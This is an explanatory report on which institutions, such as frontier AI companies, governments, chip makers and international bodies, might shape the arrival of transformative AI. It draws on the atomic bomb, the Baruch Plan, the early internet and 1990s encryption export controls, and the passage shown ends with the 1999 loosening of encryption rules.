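# Which institutions would matter when transformative AI arrives, and why that is hard to predict

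## Transformative AI and what it means for an institution to matter

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. If it arrives, and especially if it arrives quickly, someone will have to decide who may build it, who may use it and what to do when it goes wrong. Those decisions could fall to institutions such as the companies that train the most capable models, the governments of the United States and China, courts, investors and international organisations. People who work on AI policy disagree about which of these would shape the outcome, and they have to act on their guesses years in advance.

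### Transformative AI and the intelligence explosion

Holden Karnofsky introduced the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), while he was at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. He gave the rough definition above and a more detailed one, which is met if any of three conditions holds. The first is that AI can do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop another technology that drives a change on that scale. The second is that AI can do the work that accounted for most full-time jobs, or over half of the world's wages, in 2016, at about the cost of hiring people. The third is that an AI technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, drives such a change directly.

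Karnofsky wanted a broader term than "artificial general intelligence", which means a machine able to do any intellectual task that a person can. A system that far outdid people at forming and testing scientific hypotheses, and at little else, could still be transformative. Different routes to transformation would involve different institutions. Drug regulators have to approve new medicines, autonomous weapons concern defence ministries first, and mass replacement of workers would affect tax and welfare systems.

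Definitions of "transformative AI" vary. Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applies the term to any AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power. Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* sets a higher bar, requiring change on the scale of the industrial revolution, and warns that people who speak of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean something smaller.

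How fast the change comes is separate from how large it is. An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven speed-up that packs years of AI progress into months or less. It could happen if AI takes over AI research and so improves the systems that do the research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and people at OpenAI and Anthropic, take this possibility seriously in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

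AI already does a good deal of that research. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues. The share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of judgement at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice of next step held up against a human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people finish in hours or days, and Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains are still too small to set off an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

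They also expect progress during an explosion to move faster than normal policymaking. An institution that needs two years after noticing a problem to put a decision into effect cannot influence events that are over in six months, unless it prepared the decision beforehand.

### Institutions, and what it takes for one to matter

Economists use the word "institution" more narrowly than most people do. Douglass North's Nobel prize lecture, *Economic Performance through Time* (1993), defines institutions as the rules of the game and organisations as the players. The rules include laws and constitutions, but also norms, conventions and codes of conduct, and the way people enforce them. The players include parties, regulators, firms, trade unions and universities. Everyday English uses "institution" for both, and we need both senses to answer the question about AI. In this report, an institution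 is therefore either an organisation or a lasting set of rules, such as a market or a body of law, through which people decide things together.

North's distinction between rules and players is still useful because each shapes the other. If the rules reward piracy, he says, pirate organisations will appear. But players also write the rules, and North holds that formal rules generally serve whoever had the bargaining power to make them. So a law that seems to restrain a powerful company may be one the company wanted, and repealing it might change little.

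In this report, an institution matters if the outcome would have been different had it been absent or acted differently. This often goes along with size, fame or legal responsibility, but is distinct from them.

The American reaction to Sputnik shows that an institution can be large, famous and legally in charge and still end up with a policy it tried to avoid. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957. As Dafoe recounts, US intelligence already knew about the Soviet progress, and the Eisenhower administration, which did not want a space race, tried to persuade Americans that the satellite was not very important. Within months public alarm had redirected US technology policy anyway, and the government had set up the military research agency now called DARPA. At the other extreme, Caleb Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* (2026), points out that on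 at least two occasions in the nuclear era the whole system depended on the judgement of a single Soviet officer.

The definition is hard to apply. Suppose a chip maker refuses to supply an AI company, and a rival sells the company equivalent chips a week later. The refusal was a real exercise of power, but it changed nothing. Inaction is also hard to judge. A legislature that passes no law on AI leaves things as they would be if no legislature existed, so it does not matter by the first half of the definition, but it may matter a great deal by the second, since it could have acted. Nobody can rerun history with one institution removed, but historians can look for evidence of what other people were preparing to do at the time, whose decision made them change their plans, and how long it took.

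### Formal and real authority

People with the right to make a decision often don't control it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. A car owner has formal authority over repairs because a mechanic needs the owner's permission to replace the gearbox. But most owners cannot tell whether a gearbox needs replacing, so they agree when the mechanic recommends it. The mechanic therefore has real authority over the repair.

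In their model, a boss learns what she needs to know about the options with probability *E*, and her subordinate does so with probability *e*. When the boss knows, she picks the option she likes best. When only the subordinate knows, he proposes the option he likes best. She approves it because his interests overlap at least partly with hers and choosing blindly could turn out worse. So he gets his way with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If the boss is well informed one time in five and the subordinate nine times in ten, he decides in 72% of cases, even though she could overrule him each time. She decides in 20%, and in the remaining 8% neither knows enough and nothing happens.

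In Aghion and Tirole's account, real authority shifts to subordinates when the boss has too many matters to oversee or when a decision is urgent. An intelligence explosion would create both conditions. Governments would also start out poorly informed, because much of the information about how far automation has gone exists only inside the companies. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either do not properly cover AI that companies use internally for research or do not specify what the companies must report. On Aghion and Tirole's model, a government could keep all its legal powers and still end up approving whatever the companies propose. Something similar could happen inside the companies, as staff supervise AI research that they follow less and less closely.

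The model implies this, but it leaves out sources of real authority other than information. A chip maker can withhold chips and a government can send the police, whether or not either understands the technology. For AI, then, real authority has to mean, more broadly, the ability to get a decision carried out, whoever holds the legal right to make it.

### The candidates

*Advanced AI governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, maps the actors who might shape advanced AI and the levers available to each. The main candidates and their powers are these:

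- Leaders of frontier AI companies, meaning those that train the most capable models, choose what to train and release; boards can usually dismiss them, and staff can refuse the work or leave with the know-how.
- Executive departments buy AI, restrict its export and classify research, while legislatures write laws and vote money, and courts can block what either of them does.
- China's government can steer money through a very large economy, pool citizens' data and keep foreign competitors out.
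- Chip makers and cloud providers supply the computing power that every large model needs, and investors supply the money that pays for it.
- International bodies set common standards and check whether states comply, with whatever powers the states have granted them.
- Outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, measure what AI systems can do and publish the results, but they cannot order anyone to do anything.

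Few of these powers are effective alone. An evaluator's finding has no effect until a company, a regulator or a newspaper acts on it. A ministry that orders a company to stop training a model needs somebody who can tell whether training has stopped. The general public is not on the list because it seldom decides anything directly, but the Sputnik case suggests it can influence several of the bodies that do.

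### Where the question comes from

The worry that nobody can name the right institutions in advance goes back at least to *Can We Survive Technology?*, an essay the mathematician John von Neumann (1955) published in *Fortune* while he was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. Since the eighteenth century, he wrote, societies had absorbed new technology by spreading it over more territory and joining territories into larger political units. Human reaction times and habits hardly change, so faster machines had mostly made operations larger rather than quicker. By 1955 this expansion had reached the size of the earth, and nation states had become too small for the technologies they were supposed to manage.

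Von Neumann then rejected the obvious remedies. Banning dangerous technologies would fail because useful and harmful techniques lie too close together. Secrecy would last perhaps five years. A worldwide ban would need an authority so powerful that it could exist only if states had already settled their conflicts. He would have preferred an end to war, but he noted that the revulsion after the First World War had faded within twenty years. That left "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He thought new political forms would be necessary, but experience showed that the political effects of new technology are unpredictable and that most "first guesses" about them are wrong.

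He offered no cases in support of that last claim, so it rests on his experience and judgement. His own technical forecasts in the same essay support it indirectly, because they failed. He thought that energy might be free within a few decades and that large-scale intervention in the climate would probably come at about the same time, but neither happened. Watney believes that the political claim held up too, and lists what the following decades produced: the International Atomic Energy Agency, the test ban treaties, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The list shows that new political forms came, but not whether people could have predicted them. Settling that would require comparing, case by case, what people expected with what happened.

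Dafoe's 2018 agenda turned the worry into a research programme. It divides the study of AI governance into three parts, which Dafoe compares to parts of planning a city. The first is what is technically possible, which for a city includes the price and strength of steel. The second, which he calls AI politics, is the competing aims of those involved, such as a city's developers, residents and businesses. The third is what the best master plan would be. The question of which institutions would matter belongs to AI politics. Under that heading, Dafoe asks when and how various actors will become concerned and influential, and under what circumstances a state would take control of AI research or close it off. He also asks how nuclear weapons, electrification and other precedents fail as analogies.

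Dafoe wrote that building the right institutions is plausibly close to both necessary and sufficient for dealing with the extreme risks of AI. He argued that these risks are externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them, across borders and generations, so no single company or country has enough incentive to prevent them. This argument supports the importance of institutions as a whole but doesn't rank them, and some of the facts that could inform a ranking have since changed. In 2018 Dafoe wrote that basic AI research was done in the open, though he warned that this might not last. Eight years later, Chan and colleagues worry that companies could automate much of their research without anyone outside noticing.

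### Why the answer affects decisions now

Institutions take years to build, but they may have only brief opportunities to use their powers. Watney, who is head of public policy at Coefficient Giving, describes American policy as changing little for long periods and then changing suddenly. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act and created the Department of Homeland Security after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The United States created NASA within a year of Sputnik. At such moments lawmakers turn to whatever proposals and experts are already available, and someone has to have funded them beforehand.

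So funders must choose based on a guess about who will hold power. Watney is setting up a team to strengthen the institutions that will have to deal with powerful AI. He estimates that it would cost about $84 million a year to equip the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's body for assessing AI, to carry out its part of the government's AI plan. The same money could go to staff for Congress, to private auditors or to a board that investigates AI accidents. If company boards or officials in Beijing make the important decisions, much of the money spent in Washington will have had little influence on those decisions. Watney concedes that nobody knows when the decisive moments will come or who will be in power then.

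His partial answer is that good institutions have much in common. A government that can respond quickly to a new cybersecurity weakness is also more likely to run its drug trials well, so general competence helps in many futures, and a funder need not predict which one will happen. This works better within a single government than across different kinds of institution, because a well-staffed agency does not make a company's board more competent.

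The choice is harder still for individuals. Watney expects a shortage of people more than of money. A foundation can divide its grants among ten institutions, but an engineer who spends the next five years at one agency cannot spend them at an AI company or on a Senate committee's staff.

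## The atomic bomb: who was expected to control it and who did

People debating AI governance often cite the atomic bomb as a precedent. Between 1934 and 1957, at least nine bodies held some responsibility for the bomb or for plans to control it, and the people closest to the work often misjudged which would end up in charge.

### A secret patent and a committee with $6,000

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. If an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more, and a large enough mass would release enormous energy. He knew what that might mean because he had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in a war in 1956 and a conference then sets up a world government. Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968) calls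 the novel realistic up to the conference and "a little, shall I say, utopian" after it. Wells predicted the technology much better than the institutions, and his was the kind of failed first guess von Neumann had in mind.

Szilard applied for a patent in the spring of 1934 and wanted it kept secret. In England only the government could keep a patent secret, so he offered it to the government. The War Office let him explain his ideas to its research department at Woolwich on 27 September 1935. Eleven days later the War Office's Director of Artillery, Coombes (1935), wrote that there appeared to be "no reason to keep the specification secret". The Admiralty took the patent instead and sealed it in 1936.

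The historian Alex Wellerstein argues on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that the War Office was reasonable to dismiss the patent at the time, though its answer looks like a blunder now. Nobody had yet discovered fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus. Szilard could not name an element that would work, and much of his scheme relied on hypothetical particles. The patent did not describe a bomb, or really even a reactor. Szilard himself gave up on the idea and wrote to the Admiralty in December 1938 to withdraw the patent, just before he heard that Otto Hahn had split uranium in Berlin.

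The Admiralty's secrecy made no difference either. Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of hearing the news of fission in January 1939, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022). Szilard then tried to persuade physicists to keep their results secret. Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and by the end of April German officials had met secretly to discuss fission and started a project.

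It was also hard to guess which country would pay for such work. The physicist Patrick Blackett had told Szilard that he would have no luck in England but might in Russia, where the government would give him all the money he needed. But Britain started the first concerted bomb programme (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). The Soviet programme still had only about 20 scientists in 1943.

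Szilard, who had moved to America in 1938, did not expect the US government to lead. He wanted its approval, which he hoped would help him raise money from foundations. He also asked the Union Carbon and Carbide Company to lend him about $2,000 worth of graphite for an experiment. Its head of research replied that he could not gamble with the stockholders' money and asked about practical applications. Szilard could not yet describe any, and the company declined. The Navy had listened to Fermi earlier in the year and offered nothing.

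Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, which Szilard drafted, is dated 2 August 1939 and reached him in October. Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory. At its first meeting, on 21 October, the Army's representative told the physicists that morale, not weapons, wins wars, but the committee promised them $6,000.

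Briggs now had formal authority over American uranium research, but he did little with it. The $6,000 arrived the following spring. In June 1940 he called together a group of technical advisers and opened the meeting by telling them he would dissolve the group that same day. Several members were foreigners or recent citizens, and he feared a congressional investigation if the government spent heavily on their advice and the chain reaction failed. Szilard recalled that dissolving the group stopped the work for six months.

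### From the Bureau of Standards to the Army

By 1941 British scientists were ahead. Their MAUD committee had worked out that a bomb made of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits easily, would need fast neutrons. The American programme had overlooked this for two years. The British sent the committee's report to Briggs, who filed it away without showing it to his scientists. In August the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to find out why nobody had answered. He told Ernest Lawrence, a leading American physicist, about the results, and both men argued for the bomb in Washington.

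Ord credits Oliphant's visit with bringing about the American commitment. But Briggs was already losing control. Vannevar Bush, an engineer, had persuaded Roosevelt to create a National Defense Research Committee in June 1940, and a year later he got a stronger body, the Office of Scientific Research and Development. The Nuclear Museum explains that Bush reported directly to the president and could use the White House's prestige against other agencies. According to *Vannevar Bush and Ernest Lawrence*, a history from Y-12, one of the project's former uranium plants, Briggs was reporting to Bush by the summer of 1941. Oliphant may therefore have hastened a change that would have come anyway.

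On 6 December 1941, the day before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Bush's deputy James Conant told Briggs's section that an "all out" effort would begin. Smyth notes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account, that nobody had formally consulted the section about the reorganisation. After receiving Einstein's letter, the government took about 26 months to decide on an effort of the scale the task needed.

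Bush's civilians kept the lead for only a few months. In March 1942 the Army Corps of Engineers began to attend the section's meetings, because the project needed secrecy and someone who could build very large factories. That summer the Corps set up the Manhattan Engineer District, which gave the Manhattan Project its name, and the scientists' section became a committee for managing relations with the Army. Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants on 28 December, according to OSTI's *The Manhattan Project*, and the Army now ran the programme.

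Ord estimates that the United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the three years before it fully committed to the project and $1.8 billion in the three years after. The later sum is 300,000 times what Briggs's committee first promised. At its peak, the project employed one in every thousand Americans.

Ord also treats the war as something of a natural experiment, since all five major powers attempted a bomb. Germany's programme had moderate official support by 1939 and Britain's by 1940, but only the United States made a major commitment, and it alone finished a bomb during the war. This suggests that political decisions mattered and that knowing the physics was not enough. The comparison cannot show how much of the American success was due to Bush or the Army, because the United States was also richer than the others and out of reach of enemy bombers.

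### Who would own the bomb in peacetime

In May 1945 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, formed the Interim Committee to advise on using the bomb and on controlling atomic energy after the war, until Congress created a permanent body. The Army looked likely to keep a large share of control. The May–Johnson Bill, which had military backing, reached Congress in October, and Bush, Conant and Oppenheimer supported it.

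Most rank-and-file atomic scientists opposed it and campaigned for civilian control. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December, and in August 1946, a year after Hiroshima, the Atomic Energy Act created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Anyone who took the most senior scientists as a guide to the outcome would have been wrong.

Officials could have formal authority over the bomb without knowing how many existed. In January 1946 military planners assumed they had 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven. President Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when David Lilienthal, chairman of the new Atomic Energy Commission, told him how few there were. Secrecy had left Truman and the planners in the position of the uninformed boss in Aghion and Tirole's model.

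### The plan for international ownership

The most ambitious proposal would have taken the bomb away from national governments. In January 1946 the State Department asked a committee under Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the department's second-ranking official, to work out how international control might operate. Oppenheimer and other consultants wrote most of the resulting Acheson–Lilienthal report, which they finished in March.

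The Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that inspections alone would not work. If countries could own uranium mines and enrichment plants, inspectors would always have to guess what the owners intended. The report therefore proposed a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own the mines and run every activity with military uses. It would supply national power stations with fuel treated to make it hard to use in bombs, and it would spread its own plants among countries so that no state would gain too much if the system broke down. The United States would hand over its bombs at the end of a series of stages, but the report set no date for it to stop making new ones.

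The proposal depended on the consultants' belief that "denaturing" reactor fuel, by mixing in another isotope, would make it very hard to use in a bomb. Other scientists soon said, correctly, that this was impractical.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas and made several changes. Private companies would keep the mining. Violators would face swift punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The first stage would be a survey of Soviet uranium, while the United States would offer nothing comparable. Baruch presented the revised plan on 14 June 1946 to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which was set up to negotiate controls, saying, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams,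 2005).

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal to destroy all atomic bombs within three months of a treaty and keep the veto. In December, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan failed because control was pointless without Soviet consent.

Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes would each have been enough to sink the plan:

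- Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown the Americans where to bomb.
- The order of the stages favoured the United States. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, its scientific progress and its uranium reserves, and that the plan asked it to show both first.
- Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb after Hiroshima.
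- Many American officials wanted to keep theirs, partly because they had too few soldiers left to defend Western Europe.

American officials also felt little urgency because they expected the monopoly to last. Planners assumed in one war plan that it would probably continue until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

On this reading, Baruch's choices hardly mattered. He fought hardest over the veto, but critics pointed out at the time that if a great power broke the treaty, the only real sanction would be war, with or without a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved international control, and that only very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945, might have. But they rely mainly on American sources, because historians have written much less about Soviet decisions.

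Zaidi and Dafoe draw several lessons for AI and other powerful technologies. A shocking new technology and a sense of international crisis can turn a radical proposal into official policy, but much of the support may be shallow or cynical. Technical experts can shape the proposals, though they need political skill to get them adopted. Secrecy and domestic quarrels distort decisions. In 1946, for example, American scientists spent more effort on the fight over civilian control at home than on examining the international plan. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is a single case and that one large shock could have changed the outcome, so readers should learn more from how people behaved than from the result.

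The case also shows that official endorsement can be a weak guide to which institutions will matter. In the summer of 1946, a proposed international authority for atomic energy had a detailed design, the backing of prominent scientists and the formal support of the only country with the bomb, but it was never created.

The UN dissolved its commission in 1952. President Eisenhower proposed a new agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency began in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima. It promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert material to weapons, but it does not own the world's uranium. Röhrlich stresses in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Eisenhower also wanted to legitimise nuclear power and shape the new world order. States adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most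 reliable ones. The number of atomic bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

Signore Galilei's blog essay *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) concludes from this that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible for AI than one powerful monopoly. That is plausible, but the weaker agency's survival doesn't show that it was strong enough, and Britain, France and China had all tested bombs by 1964.

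### What the analogy is good for

In this report, a historical analogy is an inference that AI will follow the same course as an earlier technology because the two are alike in relevant ways. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case and sorts them into four problem areas.

One group covers the early years, when scientists and officials first tried to control a technology they barely understood. Another covers rivalry between states. It includes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that countries could deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects, much as nuclear powers deter attack. A third looks for models for international institutions and treaties, most often the International Atomic Energy Agency. The fourth and newest covers domestic safety regulation,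 and borrows from the licensing, liability and accident reporting of nuclear power stations.

Hatz argues that most of the uses she found for comparing AI with nuclear weapons do not require the two to be closely alike. She is replying to critics, who often object that the technologies are too different for the comparison to work. Nuclear strategy supplies concepts, such as deterrence, that help analysts describe a rivalry and say exactly how it differs from the Cold War. Failed nuclear policies serve as warnings, and the radical proposals of 1946 make it respectable to discuss equally radical ones now. It is also useful to find out when a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

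This defence of studying the history is good but limited, because none of the three uses requires the analogy to predict who will make the decisions. The warnings also depend on more similarity between the two cases than is obvious. The Baruch Plan is a warning against an AI treaty that locks in one country's lead only if rivals today would object for the reasons Stalin did. Hatz accepts that the cases must have something in common. However, she included only works that engage with a nuclear case and make recommendations for AI, and most people who write such works have already decided that the comparison is worth making.

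To predict which institutions would matter, it is more useful to take the differences one at a time.

### Companies instead of states

Governments paid for and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas companies are developing most AI. Company leaders, boards and investors are therefore more likely to matter than their counterparts were in 1945, and a military department is less likely to be in charge from the start. Private development also complicates diplomacy. The US government owned the atomic plants that Baruch offered to hand over, but a president who made a similar offer about AI would first need the companies' cooperation, or the power to compel it.

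The atomic bomb and AI differed less at the beginning. In 1939 private companies could have taken the lead in funding the bomb, but Union Carbon and Carbide turned down the chance. Governments took over because the bomb cost a great deal and had no paying customers. Frontier AI companies need the state less because they have products to sell and can raise large sums against future sales. That could change if AI became mainly a military asset, and some forecasters expect a state-run project.

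### Material that inspectors can count

A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can weigh both. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) describes the nuclear control system as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. Horowitz and Kahn find no such material for AI. Anyone can copy a trained model, and better algorithms can partly make up for a shortage of computing power.

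Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to a countable ingredient. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best ones, using machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Horowitz and Kahn think this advantage is temporary, and point to reports of large-scale smuggling into China. Hatz cites a more hopeful study by Mauricio Baker, who argues that AI treaties could be about as verifiable as nuclear ones if negotiators focused on chips and prepared verification methods early. An international inspectorate is less likely to matter if AI has no countable ingredient. If chips can serve as one, chip makers and the officials who control exports become more likely to matter, at least until other countries can make equivalent chips.

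Uranium did not look so easy to control in the 1940s, though. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union could not quickly exploit its poorer ore, which was one reason American officials expected such a long monopoly. Röhrlich adds that the technology alone never settled which uses were peaceful and which were military, and that states argued over the distinction in most proliferation crises. Inspectors can count nuclear material today partly because governments spent decades agreeing on what to count. AI has had no comparable period of negotiation, and a fast transition would not leave time for one.

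### Power that comes all at once or by degrees

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that the strategic value of nuclear weapons is binary, since even a crude old bomb changes how other states must treat the country that has it. They say AI's value is continuous, like that of engines or electricity, because a somewhat better system brings a somewhat larger advantage. Zaidi and Dafoe note that more bombs add little once a country can strike back after any attack, but there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful.

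If AI's power grows by degrees, there may be no single event like Hiroshima to force presidents and diplomats to act. Institutions that make many routine decisions over a long time would then be more likely to matter. Horowitz and Kahn favour bodies of this kind, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel. They consider an atomic-style agency for AI a distraction.

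They allow for one exception, a breakthrough to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), which could give its creator a lasting advantage and so bring back the binary effect. In 2025 they called the idea ambiguous and unproven, but it is harder to dismiss now that Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion may be near. In that case standards bodies would be too slow, and the heads of the leading company and its home government would matter most.

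The United States gained power from the bomb only gradually. It had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and planners doubted that they could find the right Soviet targets. In 1945, James Byrnes, Truman's Secretary of State, expected the bomb to give him leverage over Moscow, and he turned to cooperation when it did not. A company or government with a sudden lead in AI might also need time to turn it into authority over others, although it could copy software much faster than the Army could build bombs.

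## The internet and encryption: government funding, private standards and export controls

The US military paid for the first internet research, but engineers and companies came to set most of the internet's rules. In the 1990s American officials tried to keep control of encryption, which makes messages and payments unreadable to outsiders, but they had largely given up by 2000.

### How the internet left government hands

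*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes how the handover happened. DARPA, the agency set up after Sputnik, funded the first contracts, and public money paid for test networks through the 1970s. In 1974 Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn published the design of TCP/IP, the common rules that let separate networks exchange data.

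The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic research, managed the main long-distance network in the 1980s. It told its regional networks to look for commercial customers, partly to lower costs, and encouraged companies to build their own long-distance networks. In 1995 it stopped funding its network, and private companies took over the infrastructure.

Engineers wrote the internet's technical rules, mainly through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), where people propose and criticise designs in open documents called Requests for Comments. The International Telecommunication Union, which already set telephone standards, had more closed and formal procedures, and it did not take over this work. Since 1998 a non-profit, ICANN, has coordinated domain names, though the US Commerce Department supervised part of its work under contract until 2016.

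The US government once asked the IETF to change its protocols to make it easier for officials to lawfully intercept communications. The engineers refused, arguing that this would weaken security and privacy. But governments kept their power over the cables, computers and companies in their territory. In 1994, for example, Congress ordered telephone carriers to keep their networks open to lawful wiretaps.

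Vermeer sees the internet as an example of the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote about the social control of technology. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can yet see what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, changing the technology is expensive. For instance, a different early design for domain names might have made censorship harder, but few people were thinking about censorship then.

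### Encryption as a munition

Until the 1970s, encryption was almost entirely a government business. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method called public key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to scramble a message to them, and keeps secret a second key, the only one that can unscramble it.

This worried the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. It tried and failed to get the NSF to stop funding such research. It also warned the organisers of an academic symposium that the event would break arms export rules, which led to bad press and congressional hearings. In 1979 the agency began to discuss its concerns openly with universities, and the two sides agreed on a limited security review of research papers. Vermeer considers this early compromise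 a success, but thinks it later collapsed partly because officials stopped consulting companies.

The government's main legal power was export control. The State Department classed encryption products as munitions, so companies needed a licence to sell them abroad. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), most systems with keys longer than 40 bits were still on the munitions list in the mid-1990s, and the NSA had a strong advisory role in licensing.

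A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. Every extra bit doubles the number, so finding a 56-bit key by trying every value can take 65,536 times as long. The 40-bit export limit let American companies sell foreigners encryption that the NSA could break. The companies could sell stronger products at home, but many could not afford to make two versions and sold the weak one to everybody, so the limit also restricted what Americans could buy.

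### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a way to give the public strong encryption without losing the ability to wiretap. As *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) explains, telephone makers would install the Clipper chip, a government-designed microchip that encrypted calls with a secret NSA algorithm. Each chip had its own key, and the Commerce and Treasury departments would each store half of it, an arrangement called key escrow. With every call, the chip would also transmit data that officials needed to recover the key for that conversation. Police with legal authority could then obtain both halves of the chip's key and listen.

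Adoption was voluntary, but the government planned to buy so many of the devices that the market would follow. Two of the 320 public comments it received were favourable, but it made the system a federal standard in February 1994. A few months later Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, showed that users could bypass the block of data that gave police access and still use the encryption.

Kehl and colleagues, who worked for an advocacy group that favours strong encryption, call Blaze's discovery the "final death blow" for the chip. But the administration kept trying to get key escrow adopted in other forms. In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to develop products with recoverable keys. Private firms would be allowed to hold the keys. Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to work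 on this, and more than fifty eventually joined.

The plan also needed other governments' support, because foreign customers were unlikely to want products whose keys the US government could get. In 1997 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it. The administration dropped the policy around that time.

### Phil Zimmermann and Daniel Bernstein

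Meanwhile, individuals were testing whether export rules could stop the spread of software. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991. He had hurried to finish it because Senator Joe Biden had put language into a bill saying that communications companies should make sure the government could read their customers' messages. PGP soon spread abroad over the internet, and in 1993 the US Customs Service opened a criminal investigation into whether someone had exported it illegally. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason. By then PGP was available around the world, and a conviction could not have reversed that, though it might have deterred other programmers.

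Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department for permission before publishing Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The department told him he needed an arms export licence for the code, for the academic paper about it, and even for instructions in English. It later exempted the paper. Bernstein sued in February 1995, arguing that the rules violated his right to free speech.

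Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that computer source code counts as speech under the First Amendment. That November, President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department's export rules to the Commerce Department's. Patel struck down the old rules in December and the new ones in August 1997, but she suspended the August order while the government appealed.

Two of the three judges in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, 1999) agreed with her. They objected that officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy, that applicants could not challenge a refusal in court, and that there was no deadline once a case reached the president. They thought this amounted to a licensing system for scientific speech.

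The ruling never became a lasting precedent because the court withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that Bernstein continued to challenge the new rules and lost in 2003, because Patel decided he no longer had standing to sue. Other judges had ruled differently on similar claims. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* explains that the result generally depended on whether a court saw encryption code mainly as expression or as a working tool.

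### The government gives way

In September 1998 the administration allowed exports of 56-bit products without a licence and dropped the demand for recoverable keys. On 16 September 1999 the White House announced that it would lift nearly all export limits on retail encryption, whatever the key length, although the Justice Department, the FBI and the intelligence agencies had pressed it not to.

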